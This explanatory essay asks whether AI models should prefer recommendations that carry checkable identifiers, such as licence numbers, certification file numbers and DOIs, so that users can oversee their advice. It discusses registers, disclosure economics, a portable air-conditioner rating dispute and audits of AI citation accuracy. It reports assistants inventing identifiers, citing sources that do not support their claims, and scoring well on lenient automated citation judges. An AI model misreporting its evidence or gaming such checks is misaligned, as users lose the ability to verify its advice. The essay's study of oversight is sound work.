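# Checkable identifiers in AI advice as a means of user oversight

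## What identifiers, marks and registers are, and what a check can show

People ask AI assistants which electrician to hire, which charger to buy, where to keep their savings and which papers to read. An assistant can answer with just a name, or it can add an identifier, which is a number, code or mark pointing to a record that neither the assistant nor the seller controls. A regulator, certifier or index usually keeps these records in a public list called a register. A recommendation is checkable if the user can look up its identifier independently of the assistant. If an assistant deliberately favoured checkable recommendations, ordinary users could test part of its advice, which would give them a modest form of oversight.

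A homeowner in Sacramento who wants a new 240-volt circuit for a clothes dryer might ask an assistant for a licensed electrician. One possible answer names a local firm, calls it licensed and mentions its good reviews. Another names a different firm and gives its state licence number, the class of licence (C-10, electrical) and the board that issued it. The second answer isn't necessarily better advice, since the first firm may do neater work for less money. The homeowner can check the first answer too, because California's lookup also accepts business names, but names can be shared or misspelt, while a licence number identifies a single record. The second answer also commits the assistant to a claim that the homeowner could disprove in a couple of minutes.

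### The main kinds

The licence number in that answer comes from the Contractors State License Board (CSLB), the California agency that licenses the building trades. Anyone can enter it on CSLB's *Check a Contractor License or Home Improvement Salesperson (HIS) Registration* page, which accepts up to eight digits and no letters. Users can also search by the name of the business or a person on the licence.

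In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gives financial firms a firm reference number. One business may hold several. Tembo, which sells mortgages and savings accounts, lists 952652 for its mortgage and insurance company, 928010 for its savings company and 913654 for open banking, the technology through which customers share their bank data. A customer can search for these numbers in the FCA's Financial Services Register. Since December 2025 the FCA has also offered a simpler tool, the Firm Checker. According to FIN's *FCA launches “Firm Checker”* (2025), it shows the firm's contact details and reference number and, once the consumer says which product or service they have in mind, whether the firm has permission to provide it.

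A phone charger may carry a certification mark, a sign that a named body has assessed the product against stated requirements. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, tells charger buyers to look for the marks of two testing companies, UL and Intertek (whose mark reads ETL). According to IAEI Magazine's *UL’s New Enhanced Certification Mark*, UL's newer mark includes, besides the logo, a word for what UL certified, such as "Safety" or "Energy", a country code, and an identifier that is most often a UL file number. Users can search UL Solutions' Product iQ database by file number or keyword, but they must first open an account, which is inconvenient in a shop. Anyone can instead ask UL by phone or email whether a certification is valid.

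The EU energy label grades fridges, washing machines and other appliances from A to G. The supplier works out the grade and enters the model in EPREL, a database that the European Commission runs. A QR code on newer labels opens the model's entry.

The usual identifier for scholarly work is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code for an article, book or dataset. Publishers register DOIs through agencies such as Crossref, and a reader can paste one into the search box on the DOI Foundation's website. The code 10.1038/171737a0, for instance, leads to Watson and Crick's 1953 article on the structure of DNA.

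### Certification, self-declaration and registration

The amount of assessment behind these varies a great deal, but they all look much alike to a buyer, who sees a short code and perhaps an official-looking page.

Third-party certification involves the most checking. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises private laboratories such as UL and Intertek to certify equipment, and its *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010) sets out the steps. The laboratory tests a sample or prototype against a standard, a published document that sets requirements or a test method. It then inspects the factory to confirm that production units will match the sample. It issues the certification and lets the maker apply the mark only after this inspection, and its inspectors return periodically to check that the factory still makes the product the laboratory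 tested. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists a legal requirement that the laboratory be wholly independent of the product's makers, vendors and users.

A CE mark on the same charger is the manufacturer's own claim that the product meets EU requirements. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, the manufacturer affixes the mark, and no central EU body grants it. For mains-powered electrical goods, *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the manufacturer to compile a technical file, with a risk analysis, design calculations and test reports, and to declare conformity "on his sole responsibility". According to the directive's preamble, none of its procedures requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer keeps the file and the declaration for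 ten years in case the authorities ask for them.

The CE mark on a charger is legally required, but it barely counts as an identifier because it gives the shopper no public record to look up. Higher-risk products such as medical devices often need assessment by a notified body, and a four-digit number then appears beside the letters. The user can find that number in NANDO, the EU's database of notified bodies, but it identifies the assessor, not the product. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Unravel the system behind CE marking* (2017) concluded that CE marking "is not a quality label", and reported that an average of 800 products a year subject to the CE system had to be taken off the European market because they were unsafe or unhealthy. That figure doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of products on sale, but it does show that the CE mark is no guarantee of safety.

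Some investment advisers in the United States, known as exempt reporting advisers, file a form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) instead of registering with it. They and their filings appear in the SEC's search tool for investors, but the SEC does not review their abilities or qualifications. Similarly, a DOI shows that a publisher deposited a record with a registration agency, which has not judged the article.

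The word "registered" doesn't show how much assessment took place. According to the FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023), a registered firm meets certain requirements but may not provide services that need full authorisation, and its customers are unlikely to have access to the compensation scheme if it fails. Tembo describes its open-banking number as a registration and the other two as authorisations. The word means more for British electricians. Electrical Safety First, a UK charity, recommends registered electricians because their work is regularly assessed. The California licence falls between these. CSLB grants its licence classes on application and examination, so an outside body has tested the contractor's qualifications, but the board has not inspected the wiring.

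### Five questions for a full check

Finding a number in a register settles less than it seems to. A full check has to answer five questions:

1. Does the record exist?
2. Is it current?
3. Does it belong to this person, firm, product or work?
4. Does its scope, meaning what the mark or registration covers and leaves out, include what the assistant claimed?
5. Does that claim matter to the user's need?

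The Sacramento homeowner begins by typing in the license number. Contractors must print it on their advertisements, business cards and bids, but CSLB's *How do I find the right licensed contractor?* cautions that a printed number may not be valid. If nothing comes up, the assistant may have produced an invented identifier, a well-formed number that matches no record. The homeowner may also have mistyped the number. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Electrician Certification Search*, a separate lookup for individual electricians, lists other reasons for an empty result, including an application that staff have not yet entered and an error in the database. An empty result doesn't prove fraud on its own, but it is a good reason to ask the firm for its number.

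Finding a record doesn't show that its status is current, and CSLB tells homeowners to confirm that the licence is in good standing as well. When the FCA cancels a firm's authorisation, the firm disappears from the Firm Checker but stays on the full Financial Services Register, marked "No longer authorised" or "Revoked". A user who checks only whether a record exists could therefore get opposite answers from two tools run by the same regulator. Registers also lag behind events. The FCA says updates to the Firm Checker take 24 hours on average, while CSLB warns on its *Contractor's License Detail* page that, because of workload, relevant information may be missing from the database. Current status hardly applies to a CE mark, which refers to the product's compliance when it went on the market.

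A user also needs to check that the identifier belongs to the person, firm or product it is attached to. A current licence number that belongs to a different contractor is a misattached identifier, a genuine number on the wrong thing. CSLB advises asking for the contractor's pocket licence and a photo ID and checking that the names match. The FCA recommends comparing the contact details that the customer has received with those on the Firm Checker, because fraudsters set up "clone firms" that pose as authorised ones. That comparison is useful but not conclusive, since firms supply those details themselves. Product marks can also mislead. UL (2020) issued a notice about an eLink USB charger that bore a counterfeit UL mark and that UL had never evaluated for fire or shock risk.

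A homeowner could easily miss that the C-10 licence belongs to the contracting business, and that the electrician who comes may be an employee. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Electrician certification program*, electricians who work for a C-10 contractor need their own certification unless they are apprentices or trainees. To look that person up, the homeowner needs either the number on the certification card or part of the surname plus the last four digits of a driving licence or identity card, which few people will ask a stranger for.

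A licence can be real, current and correctly attached to a firm but still not cover the job. CSLB's *Description of Classifications* defines C-10 to cover any wiring or apparatus that carries electrical energy, which includes the dryer circuit. A C-7 licence covers only low-voltage systems, up to 91 volts. A residential remodelling contractor (class B-2) may replace outlets and switches as part of a job that involves at least three trades, but may extend the electrical system only if it holds the right licence or brings in a subcontractor who does. An assistant could truthfully call all three firms "licensed", but only the C-10 firm could lawfully run the new circuit itself. Chargers and gadgets raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Consumer Reports notes that a logo can seem to cover a whole product when the certification applies to one component, such as the battery.

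Whether the claim matters depends on what the homeowner is worried about. The licence record is directly useful for concerns about liability for a worker's injury, because it includes the contractor's workers' compensation insurance. It is much less useful for judging the quality of the work. Every licensed contractor must carry a $25,000 bond, but CSLB states explicitly that bonds do not assure a contractor's competence or integrity. State law restricts which complaints the board may disclose, and arbitrations stay off the record unless the contractor fails to comply with the terms. The register has no information on price, punctuality or tidiness. The FCA likewise leaves consumers to make sure that a product from an authorised firm meets their needs.

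### Why a lookup can help someone who cannot judge the advice

House wiring is a credence good, meaning the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), using the removal of an appendix as an example. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. Similarly, a dryer will run even if a loose connection behind the wall will overheat in five years. A homeowner who cannot tell good wiring from bad therefore has little chance of telling whether the assistant chose a good electrician, even once the job is finished.

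AI safety researchers call a more general version of this problem scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among the field's open problems. Much of the later research uses AI to help the human judge, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides of a question. Looking up a licence is much simpler, and calling it scalable oversight stretches the term, but the logic is related. The lookup replaces a question that the user can't answer (is this electrician any good?) with several that the user can (is the number there, is the status current, does the name match?). The homeowner can answer these by reading and matching, without knowing anything about wiring, and relies on the expert judgement the board made when it examined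 the contractor.

The borrowing works only if the user knows what the record stands for. The SEC describes fraudsters who file a Form D and then send investors a link to the filing as proof of approval, although the form has nothing to do with whether anyone is registered or licensed. An investor who follows the link finds a real record on a government site with the right name on it, so the record's existence and ownership check out, but its scope does not. To notice the problem, the investor must already know what a Form D is, or ignore the link and use the SEC's own search tool for registered professionals.

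## The case for preferring recommendations that users can check

Looking up an electrician's licence takes a couple of minutes, while getting an independent opinion on their work would mean paying another electrician to inspect it. This difference is the simplest reason for an assistant to favour recommendations that come with an identifier. No study appears to have tested such a policy as a whole, so the case for it draws on research into citations, the economics of certification, user studies and recorded failures.

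A lookup also checks the advice against a source other than the assistant. If the homeowner asks the assistant to double-check its own advice, whatever caused the original mistake, such as an outdated web page or fake reviews, may well cause it again. The licensing board compiled its record without the assistant's help, so the two are unlikely to share an error. The check isn't fully independent if the assistant also supplies the link, because the assistant then chooses where the homeowner looks. The homeowner can avoid this by typing the license number into the board's own search page.

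Identifiers also make an assistant's mistakes visible. A user can check a firm's licence number against the register, but can almost never disprove a claim that the firm is "reliable and well reviewed". A user who finds a mismatch can report a specific error, and the developer can reproduce it and count how often it occurs.

Checkable identifiers can help expose errors even though few users check them. Suppose an assistant gives the same wrong licence number to 1,000 homeowners, and each has a 1% chance of looking it up. The probability that nobody notices is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. Wikipedia's readers already rely on other people's checking. Nelson Liu, a Stanford graduate student who had audited AI search engines, said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that he almost never checks the sources Wikipedia cites and just trusts it. The protection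 is weaker for a chatbot because its users don't all see the same page, as Wikipedia's readers do. An assistant may make an error in only one conversation, where only the person who received it can catch it. Other users benefit only if that person reports the error and the developer acts.

### Four versions of the policy

An assistant could "prefer what users can check" in at least four ways:

- **Show:** rank the options as usual, and print an identifier wherever one exists.
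- **Break ties:** use identifiers only to choose between options that are otherwise about equal.
- **Weight:** count an identifier in an option's favour, so that it can overtake a slightly better rival.
- **Exclude:** leave out every option that has no identifier.

Suppose a user wants a phone charger and the assistant has found three. It scores them out of 100 on price, charging speed and reviews, giving A 88 points, B 84 and C 83. Only C has a UL file number that the user can look up. The assistant treats scores within two points of each other as tied. When it gives weight to identifiers, it adds six points to any charger that has one.

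| Version | Resulting order | Top recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Show | A, B, C (with C's file number) | A |
| Break ties | A, C, B | A |
| Weight | C (89), A (88), B (84) | C |
| Exclude | C only | C |

Tie-breaking moves C above B, but the assistant still recommends A. Weighting identifiers puts C first only if the bonus is more than five points, because A leads C by five. A bonus of four would have given the same ranking as tie-breaking. Exclusion also puts C first, but the user no longer learns that A exists. If A had scored 95, weighting would have kept it first, while exclusion would still have chosen C.

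The four versions are nearly the same rule with different settings. The assistant ranks options by *s* + *w* × *v*, where *s* is an option's ordinary score, *v* is 1 if the user can look up an identifier and 0 if not, and *w* is the bonus. Showing identifiers without favouring them sets *w* to zero, tie-breaking behaves roughly like a very small *w*, and exclusion behaves like an unlimited one. Most of the disagreement about the policy is therefore about how large *w* should be, meaning how much estimated quality the assistant should give up to make its advice checkable.

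The five points the user gives up in the charger example are the assistant's own estimate, which the user has no good way to audit. If A's reviews are fake, or the assistant's developer earns a commission on A, the lead may not exist. C's certification doesn't depend on either. The less reason a user has to trust the scores, the larger *w* should be. It should also depend on what the user cares about, since a safety certification is relevant to someone worried about fire but is almost no help in judging charging speed. Exclusion seems right where the law requires a licence, as for the dryer circuit in Sacramento, but it's much harder to defend for chargers.

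### Why silence can count against a seller

Economists have a separate argument for rewarding checkable claims, based on how sellers respond. When buyers can't learn about quality, good and bad products sell at the same price, and sellers of bad products have an incentive to keep quiet about their quality. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked what changes if sellers can make claims that anyone can verify at no cost after the sale.

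Grossman used the example of a sealed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as they like, but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a careful buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. In the general version, the seller names a set of possible qualities that includes the true one, and the buyer assumes the worst quality in the set. Every seller with something better than the worst therefore gains by being more precise, and in equilibrium all sellers reveal their true quality. He showed that this holds even for a monopolist, who has no competitors to point out what the label omits.

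Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with what he called a persuasion game. A salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The argument applies only to claims precise enough to verify. Grossman contrasted a doctor's medical school, class standing and number of malpractice suits with the statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. An assistant that calls an electrician "highly trusted" makes a similarly vague claim.

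Few shoppers reason like Grossman's buyer. Someone scrolling through forty chargers probably won't notice which listings lack a file number, let alone hold it against them. An assistant could notice every time, for every user, which is the best economic argument for weighting identifiers instead of merely showing them. If makers lose sales when the number is missing, those that already have a certification will publish it clearly, and some that don't will get one. Merely printing C's number at the bottom of the list gives the makers of A and B much less reason to do either.

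How far this applies to real markets depends on the model's assumptions. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two: the seller always has the information and everyone knows it, and disclosing it costs nothing. A charger maker that has never had its product tested has no result to hide, so its silence may mean the charger is untested rather than unsafe. Printing a file number costs almost nothing, but getting one requires tests and factory inspections, which a small firm with a good product may not have paid for.

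The no-lying assumption fails for printed marks, as the counterfeit UL mark on the eLink charger showed. It holds better when buyers look the product up in the certifier's own database, so assistants have a reason to favour identifiers over logos. Buyers must also notice what is missing. In Milgrom's example of a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A less careful buyer would be impressed by the facts reported and overlook what was left out, so an assistant that lists every certificate a product has may lead users to think the product is better than it is.

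Sellers also withhold information for reasons other than poor quality. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another team found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while slightly lower-rated ones did, to stand out from those below them. An assistant that excluded every restaurant without a displayed rating would drop some of the cleanest. Where a public record exists, the assistant could avoid this by searching it instead of relying on displayed ratings.

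### How AI developers came to attach evidence

AI developers took up checkable answers because they train assistants partly on human ratings, and the raters often know little about the subject of an answer. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 with a text-based browser, could search the web, follow links and quote passages, which it then listed as references. For *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people saw two answers with their references and chose the better one. The team considered the references crucial because without them the raters would have had to do their own research, which is difficult and subjective. Raters preferred the best WebGPT model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

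DeepMind's GopherCite made the evidence quicker to check by attaching a short quotation instead of a whole web page. The software let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in the source. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. Answers passed both tests 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least confident in, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

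The team also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and concluded that evidence can support a false claim. The model sometimes picked misleading passages, even from authoritative sources. Exact quotation guarantees that the words are in the source, just as copying a licence number from the register guarantees that the number exists, but neither shows that the passage or licence is the right one to rely on.

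By 2023 several companies were selling search engines that wrote answers with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, measured the verifiability of these answers, or how fully sources that the reader can inspect support their claims. They used two measures, citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that its citations fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. A citation that supports only part of a statement also counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does. If an answer makes four statements and its citations fully support two, recall is 50%. If it has five citations and three support their statements, precision is 60%.

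The team put 1,450 queries to each of four systems, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat, and paid 34 people to judge the answers. On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Judging an answer with citations took about four minutes on average, longer than many licence lookups.

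The systems with less accurate citations also seemed more helpful. Bing Chat had the highest precision (89.5%) and the lowest rating for usefulness, while YouChat had the lowest precision (63.6%) and the highest rating. The correlation between precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96, but this is weak evidence because there were only four systems. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that systems that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but often failed to answer the question, while systems that wrote more freely answered it better but cited less accurately. If they are right, users who judge an assistant by how helpful it seems will tend to prefer one with worse citations, which is a reason for developers to measure checkability directly.

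### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 figures are out of date because those systems have changed or disappeared. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar audit in August 2025 with 303 questions. It included "deep research" systems, which search the web in many steps and write long reports. They used a language model to label whether each source supported each statement, and its labels correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.62).

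| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

(The paper's text gives 40.3% for Gemini's citations, which contradicts its table.) Results varied considerably between products on sale at the same time, and even between two modes of GPT-5. They aren't evidence of a decline since 2023, because the questions, systems and judge were all different. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the scores are out of date for its current assistants.

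Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also found that longer source lists didn't mean better support. YouChat's reports listed 57 sources on average but cited only about a third of them in the text. The ordinary search engines' answers often cited an irrelevant page when another source would have supported the statement, so a user who followed the citation would not have found the evidence.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) saw a similar pattern when they tested whether cited links opened. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11, but GPT-5.1's links were twice as likely to be dead (8.5% against 4.2%). An assistant can look more checkable just by adding references, so a policy that rewarded the number of identifiers would be easy to satisfy without helping anyone.

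Some newer systems almost never cite works that don't exist, but real works can still be useless as evidence. In its developers' own audit, BizSage, a system that writes business research, invented none of its 894 references (*BizSage*, 2026). A rival, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five, but about 40% of its valid references came from unrelated fields. A reader who checked only whether InternAgent-1.5's references existed would have accepted nearly all of them.

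Citations can also go missing inside a system. In some deep research tools, one AI agent searches, another summarises and another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) distinguishes sentences that the earlier material doesn't fully support from sentences that it does support but whose citations were lost along the way. A lost citation is more frustrating for users, because the claim may be correct but they can no longer trace it.

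Developers now use Liu's two measures as automated test scores, which should push systems to improve. However, the automated judges can be lenient. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for scientific research assistants, instructs its judge to count a reference as supporting a claim if only the title is available and it suggests that the paper is likely to be relevant. A system could therefore score well by citing papers that do not support its claims.

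All of this evidence concerns citations, which are harder to check than most identifiers in product or professional advice. Checking a citation requires reading a page and deciding whether it supports a sentence, while a homeowner checking a licence number only has to compare a name, a status and a class code. The audits probably overstate how hard it is to check an electrician, but they give good reason to expect that assistants will sometimes cite a real record for a claim it doesn't support.

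### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's assistants should behave. The October 2025 version discusses cases in which an assistant understands a task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. One of its remedies is "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". A licence number fits that description well, so the wording supports at least showing identifiers.

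Ranking options higher because users can check them requires more care. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. A hidden six-point bonus for certified chargers would fit poorly with that principle, even if the motive were good. The assistant could avoid this problem by saying that charger A scored slightly higher and that it put charger C first because the user can look up C's certification. The user could then choose A instead.

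On 18 August 2026, OpenAI updated the document, adding a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). An assistant following the spirit of that title would tell the user whether it had opened the register or was only repeating a number from elsewhere.

A request for "a good charger" doesn't specify how much the user would give up for a checkable one. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the rules also cover underspecified instructions, especially when the assistant acts on the user's behalf and has to fill in details. An assistant that orders the charger has in effect chosen *w* for the user, who may never see the alternatives.

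Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, instructions from a business that builds on OpenAI's models outrank those of its customers, though OpenAI's higher-level rules still bind both. A retailer could therefore tell its own assistant to rank products by profit margin, and the assistant might not follow a customer's request to put certified products first. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that some of the company's models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, so a customer can't assume that every Anthropic product follows all of it.

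## The case against letting checkability decide

An identifier leads to whatever the register's keeper chose to record, which is usually something an inspector can define and measure at a reasonable cost. The buyer may care about something else. An assistant that recommends an option with a file number over one it rates five points higher in quality could be giving up what the user wanted in exchange for proof of something they never asked about. If many assistants do this, sellers will spend more on earning the number and less on everything else. A 2022 dispute over a portable air conditioner's official rating is a good test of this worry, because the rating is public, precise and easy to look up.

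### A popular air conditioner with one hose

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, searched Amazon for air conditioners and sorted them by customer rating. The top new one had 4.7 stars out of 5 and a single hose. A single-hose air conditioner takes in air from the room, cools part of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window. On a hot day, hot outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace what left. A two-hose model uses at least some outdoor air to carry the heat away, so less hot air leaks in.

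Buyers feel cool air in front of the machine and have little reason to complain. Only four of the 104 reviews gave it one star, and Wentworth saw none that mentioned hot air coming in. He concluded that markets fix only the problems that customers notice. He argued that regulation just moves the difficulty to the regulator, who also has to notice the problem.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that the regulator probably had noticed. The US government rates portable air conditioners by seasonally adjusted cooling capacity (SACC), which is the heat removed, in Btu per hour, minus the heat that leaks in. The listing Wentworth found advertised 10,000 Btu and didn't give the SACC, although four of six other highly rated listings gave both figures.

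Wentworth then read the rule behind the rating. He answered that the rating gives 80% of its weight to a test where the outdoor air is only 3°F warmer than the room.

### How the official rating treats a hot day

He was right about the weights. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2016) gives the formula:

SACC = 0.2 × capacity at 95°F + 0.8 × capacity at 83°F

Both are outdoor temperatures, and the department assumes 80°F indoors. Each capacity is the cooling the machine produces minus the heat that returns through warm hoses and leaking air. In the hot test, each pound of incoming air brings in nearly 7 Btu, about 3.8 because it is warmer than the room and 3.1 because it is more humid. In the mild test, the incoming air is barely warmer and no more humid, so each pound brings in less than 1 Btu. The department counts the flaw, but mostly under conditions where it has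 little effect.

Suppose a hypothetical one-hose machine delivers 5,000 Btu per hour at 95°F and 9,000 at 83°F, while a two-hose machine delivers 8,000 and 9,200. Their SACC ratings would be 8,200 and 8,960. The one-hose machine's rating is about 8% lower, but at 95°F it delivers 37.5% less cooling.

California's utilities and several efficiency groups wanted the department to test only at 95°F, because they expected people to use these machines mainly in the hottest weather. The manufacturers' trade association, AHAM, and the Italian company De' Longhi asked the department to cut the hot test's weight to 2%. They also opposed counting the incoming air at all, arguing that homes vary too much for any standard figure to be realistic. De' Longhi warned that counting it would drive one-hose machines off the market.

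| Weights (hot test / mild test) | Who wanted them | One hose | Two hoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | Utilities and efficiency groups | 5,000 | 8,000 | 37.5% |
| 20 / 80 | Adopted in 2016 | 8,200 | 8,960 | 8.5% |
| 2 / 98 | Manufacturers | 8,920 | 9,176 | 2.8% |

The Department of Energy turned down both manufacturers' requests. But its first proposal, in February 2015, had used only the 95°F condition for outdoor air, and it told De' Longhi that the milder conditions it had since added would ease the company's concerns. Wentworth took this as a regulator helping to make a bad product look acceptable. But according to the rule, the law requires a test that represents average use, so the department counted hours in weather data from 44 states, weighted by region. About 80% of the hours above 80°F were no hotter than 89°F, and the department assigned all of those to the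 mild test.

Counting hours gives an hour of a warm afternoon the same weight as an hour of a heatwave. The department also cited a field study of 19 machines, which estimated that portable units in homes were cooling 12% of the time at 83°F and 18% at 95°F. Adjusting the hours for that difference would raise the hot test's weight only to about 27%, and the gap in the example to about 11%, so better usage data wouldn't settle the argument. Someone who buys the machine for the three worst days of the summer cares about the 37.5%, which a seasonal average doesn't show.

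The rule has since changed, but not in a way that helps this buyer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) kept the 20/80 weights and added a second test. Manufacturers must use the second test only if the department bases new efficiency standards on it. That test gives the hot condition 14.4% of the weight. For ordinary machines, which switch on and off in mild weather, it also multiplies the mild-weather capacity by 0.6 for one hose and 0.5363 for two. With the invented figures, the ratings become 5,342 and 5,376, less than 1% apart. AHAM objected that these multipliers unfairly penalize two-hose machines.

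The rating may not last either. Efficiency standards for portable air conditioners, based on the older test, became binding in January 2025, according to the Department of Energy. Four months later, the department proposed to stop covering these products, which the National Law Review reported would also remove the standards. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 16 July 2026, still contained the older test. An assistant that relies on a public rating can lose it through a policy change unrelated to the product.

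### What a home test found

Wentworth tested his own one-hose air conditioner and published the plan in advance in *Preregistration* (johnswentworth, 2022). He would compare how far below the outdoor temperature the room settled with and without a cardboard duct attached as a second hose. He predicted that this temperature difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, while Christiano's estimate implied 33% to 43%. The actual increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, so both were wrong by the measure they had agreed on.

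A possible reason is that the room stayed 13°F cooler than the outdoors even in a run with the machine switched off, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. Compared with that baseline, the machine on its high setting cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two. Wentworth chose this comparison after seeing the data and told readers to be suspicious of it. The test also used only one machine, in one room, with a makeshift hose, so it only weakly supports a twofold difference.

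The estimate that both men later accepted came mainly from calculation. Christiano's comment on johnswentworth's plan gave this formula:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor − indoor temperature) ÷ (exhaust − indoor temperature)

With 85°F outside, 70°F inside and exhaust at 130°F, the loss is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%. The exhaust turned out to be closer to 100°F, which doubles the loss to 50%. However, about half of the air going out through the hose probably replaces air that would have leaked out anyway, which halves the loss to 25%. The humidity of the incoming air then raises it by half, to 37.5%. Christiano put the final figure at about 40%, and Wentworth endorsed his summary.

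That is much more than the official ratings suggest. In the few comparisons Christiano found, one-hose machines had SACC ratings only 10% to 15% below those of similar two-hose ones. He still thought buyers overestimated one-hose machines by less than the full loss, perhaps by 10%, because they judge a machine by how cool the room feels and care less about the rest of the house. Wentworth replied that a second hose costs about $20 on a machine that sells for $300 to $500, so buyers who understood the problem would pay for it. Another participant searched a large Dutch retailer and found only 3 two-hose models out of 694. Dutch buyers may need very little cooling, or they may not notice the flaw either.

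If an assistant cited SACC, the rating would pass most of a user's checks. It is real and current, belongs to the right model, and accounts for the leaking air. It would fail only on relevance to the user's need, which is the hardest thing for a layperson to judge.

Still, SACC did better than the alternatives. Neither the star rating nor the advertised 10,000 Btu reflected the flaw at all. Wentworth could also find SACC's weak point after about an hour and a half of reading, because the department had published its formula, its reasons and the objections. He couldn't have done that with the reviews. An assistant could read the same rule and tell a user worried about heatwaves to buy a two-hose model, even if it had the lower SACC. The episode is a good argument against a fixed bonus for anything with an official number, but a much weaker one against using official numbers at all.

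### Paying for the part of a job that shows

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when a job includes several tasks, some easier to measure than others, and rewards depend on only part of it. In one of their examples, paying teachers by their pupils' test scores might lead them to neglect the pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

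Suppose an electrician will put ten hours of care into a job for a flat fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. The customer asks for five on wiring and five on paperwork. The customer needs both, so the job's value is the hours of wiring times the hours of paperwork, or 25. The customer then offers a bonus for each hour of paperwork, the only part they can measure. The electrician now works twelve hours, all on paperwork, and the job is worth 0 × 12 = 0. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the best bonus in a case like this is zero, even if the customer can measure the paperwork perfectly.

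An assistant that favours identifiers gives manufacturers a similar bonus, in the form of sales. The air conditioner rules show how easily a measure can leave out useful work. The Department of Energy decided to measure the heat that escapes from the hoses, and efficiency groups supported this partly because it would encourage manufacturers to reduce it. The department decided against measuring heat from the casing, which averaged less than 2% of cooling capacity in its tests but reached 6.5% in one case. A manufacturer therefore gets a better rating for insulating the hoses but not for insulating the casing.

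In the newer test, the Department of Energy does the same with the energy that machines waste by switching on and off. The one-hose machines it measured were 76% to 86% as efficient in this mode as when running continuously, but it assigned 82% to all one-hose machines. Measuring each model would have taken at least an extra hour of close supervision by a technician. That seems a sensible decision for a regulator, but a manufacturer that reduces the waste gets no credit for it.

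The electrician example is deliberately extreme, because any bonus at all pulls every hour away from the wiring. In the general model, effort on one task can also make another easier. A factory that improves its inspections to keep a safety mark may well catch other defects too, and rewarding the mark would then also improve qualities it doesn't measure. Field evidence is needed to establish whether real certifiers have this effect. A small preference for identifiers also gives sellers less reason than a large one to neglect everything else.

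Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving measurable and hard-to-measure work to different people, so that pay for the first doesn't draw effort from the second. An assistant could do something similar by showing identifiers without ranking by them, although this would remove most of the pressure to disclose that Grossman's argument predicts.

### Training assistants on approval

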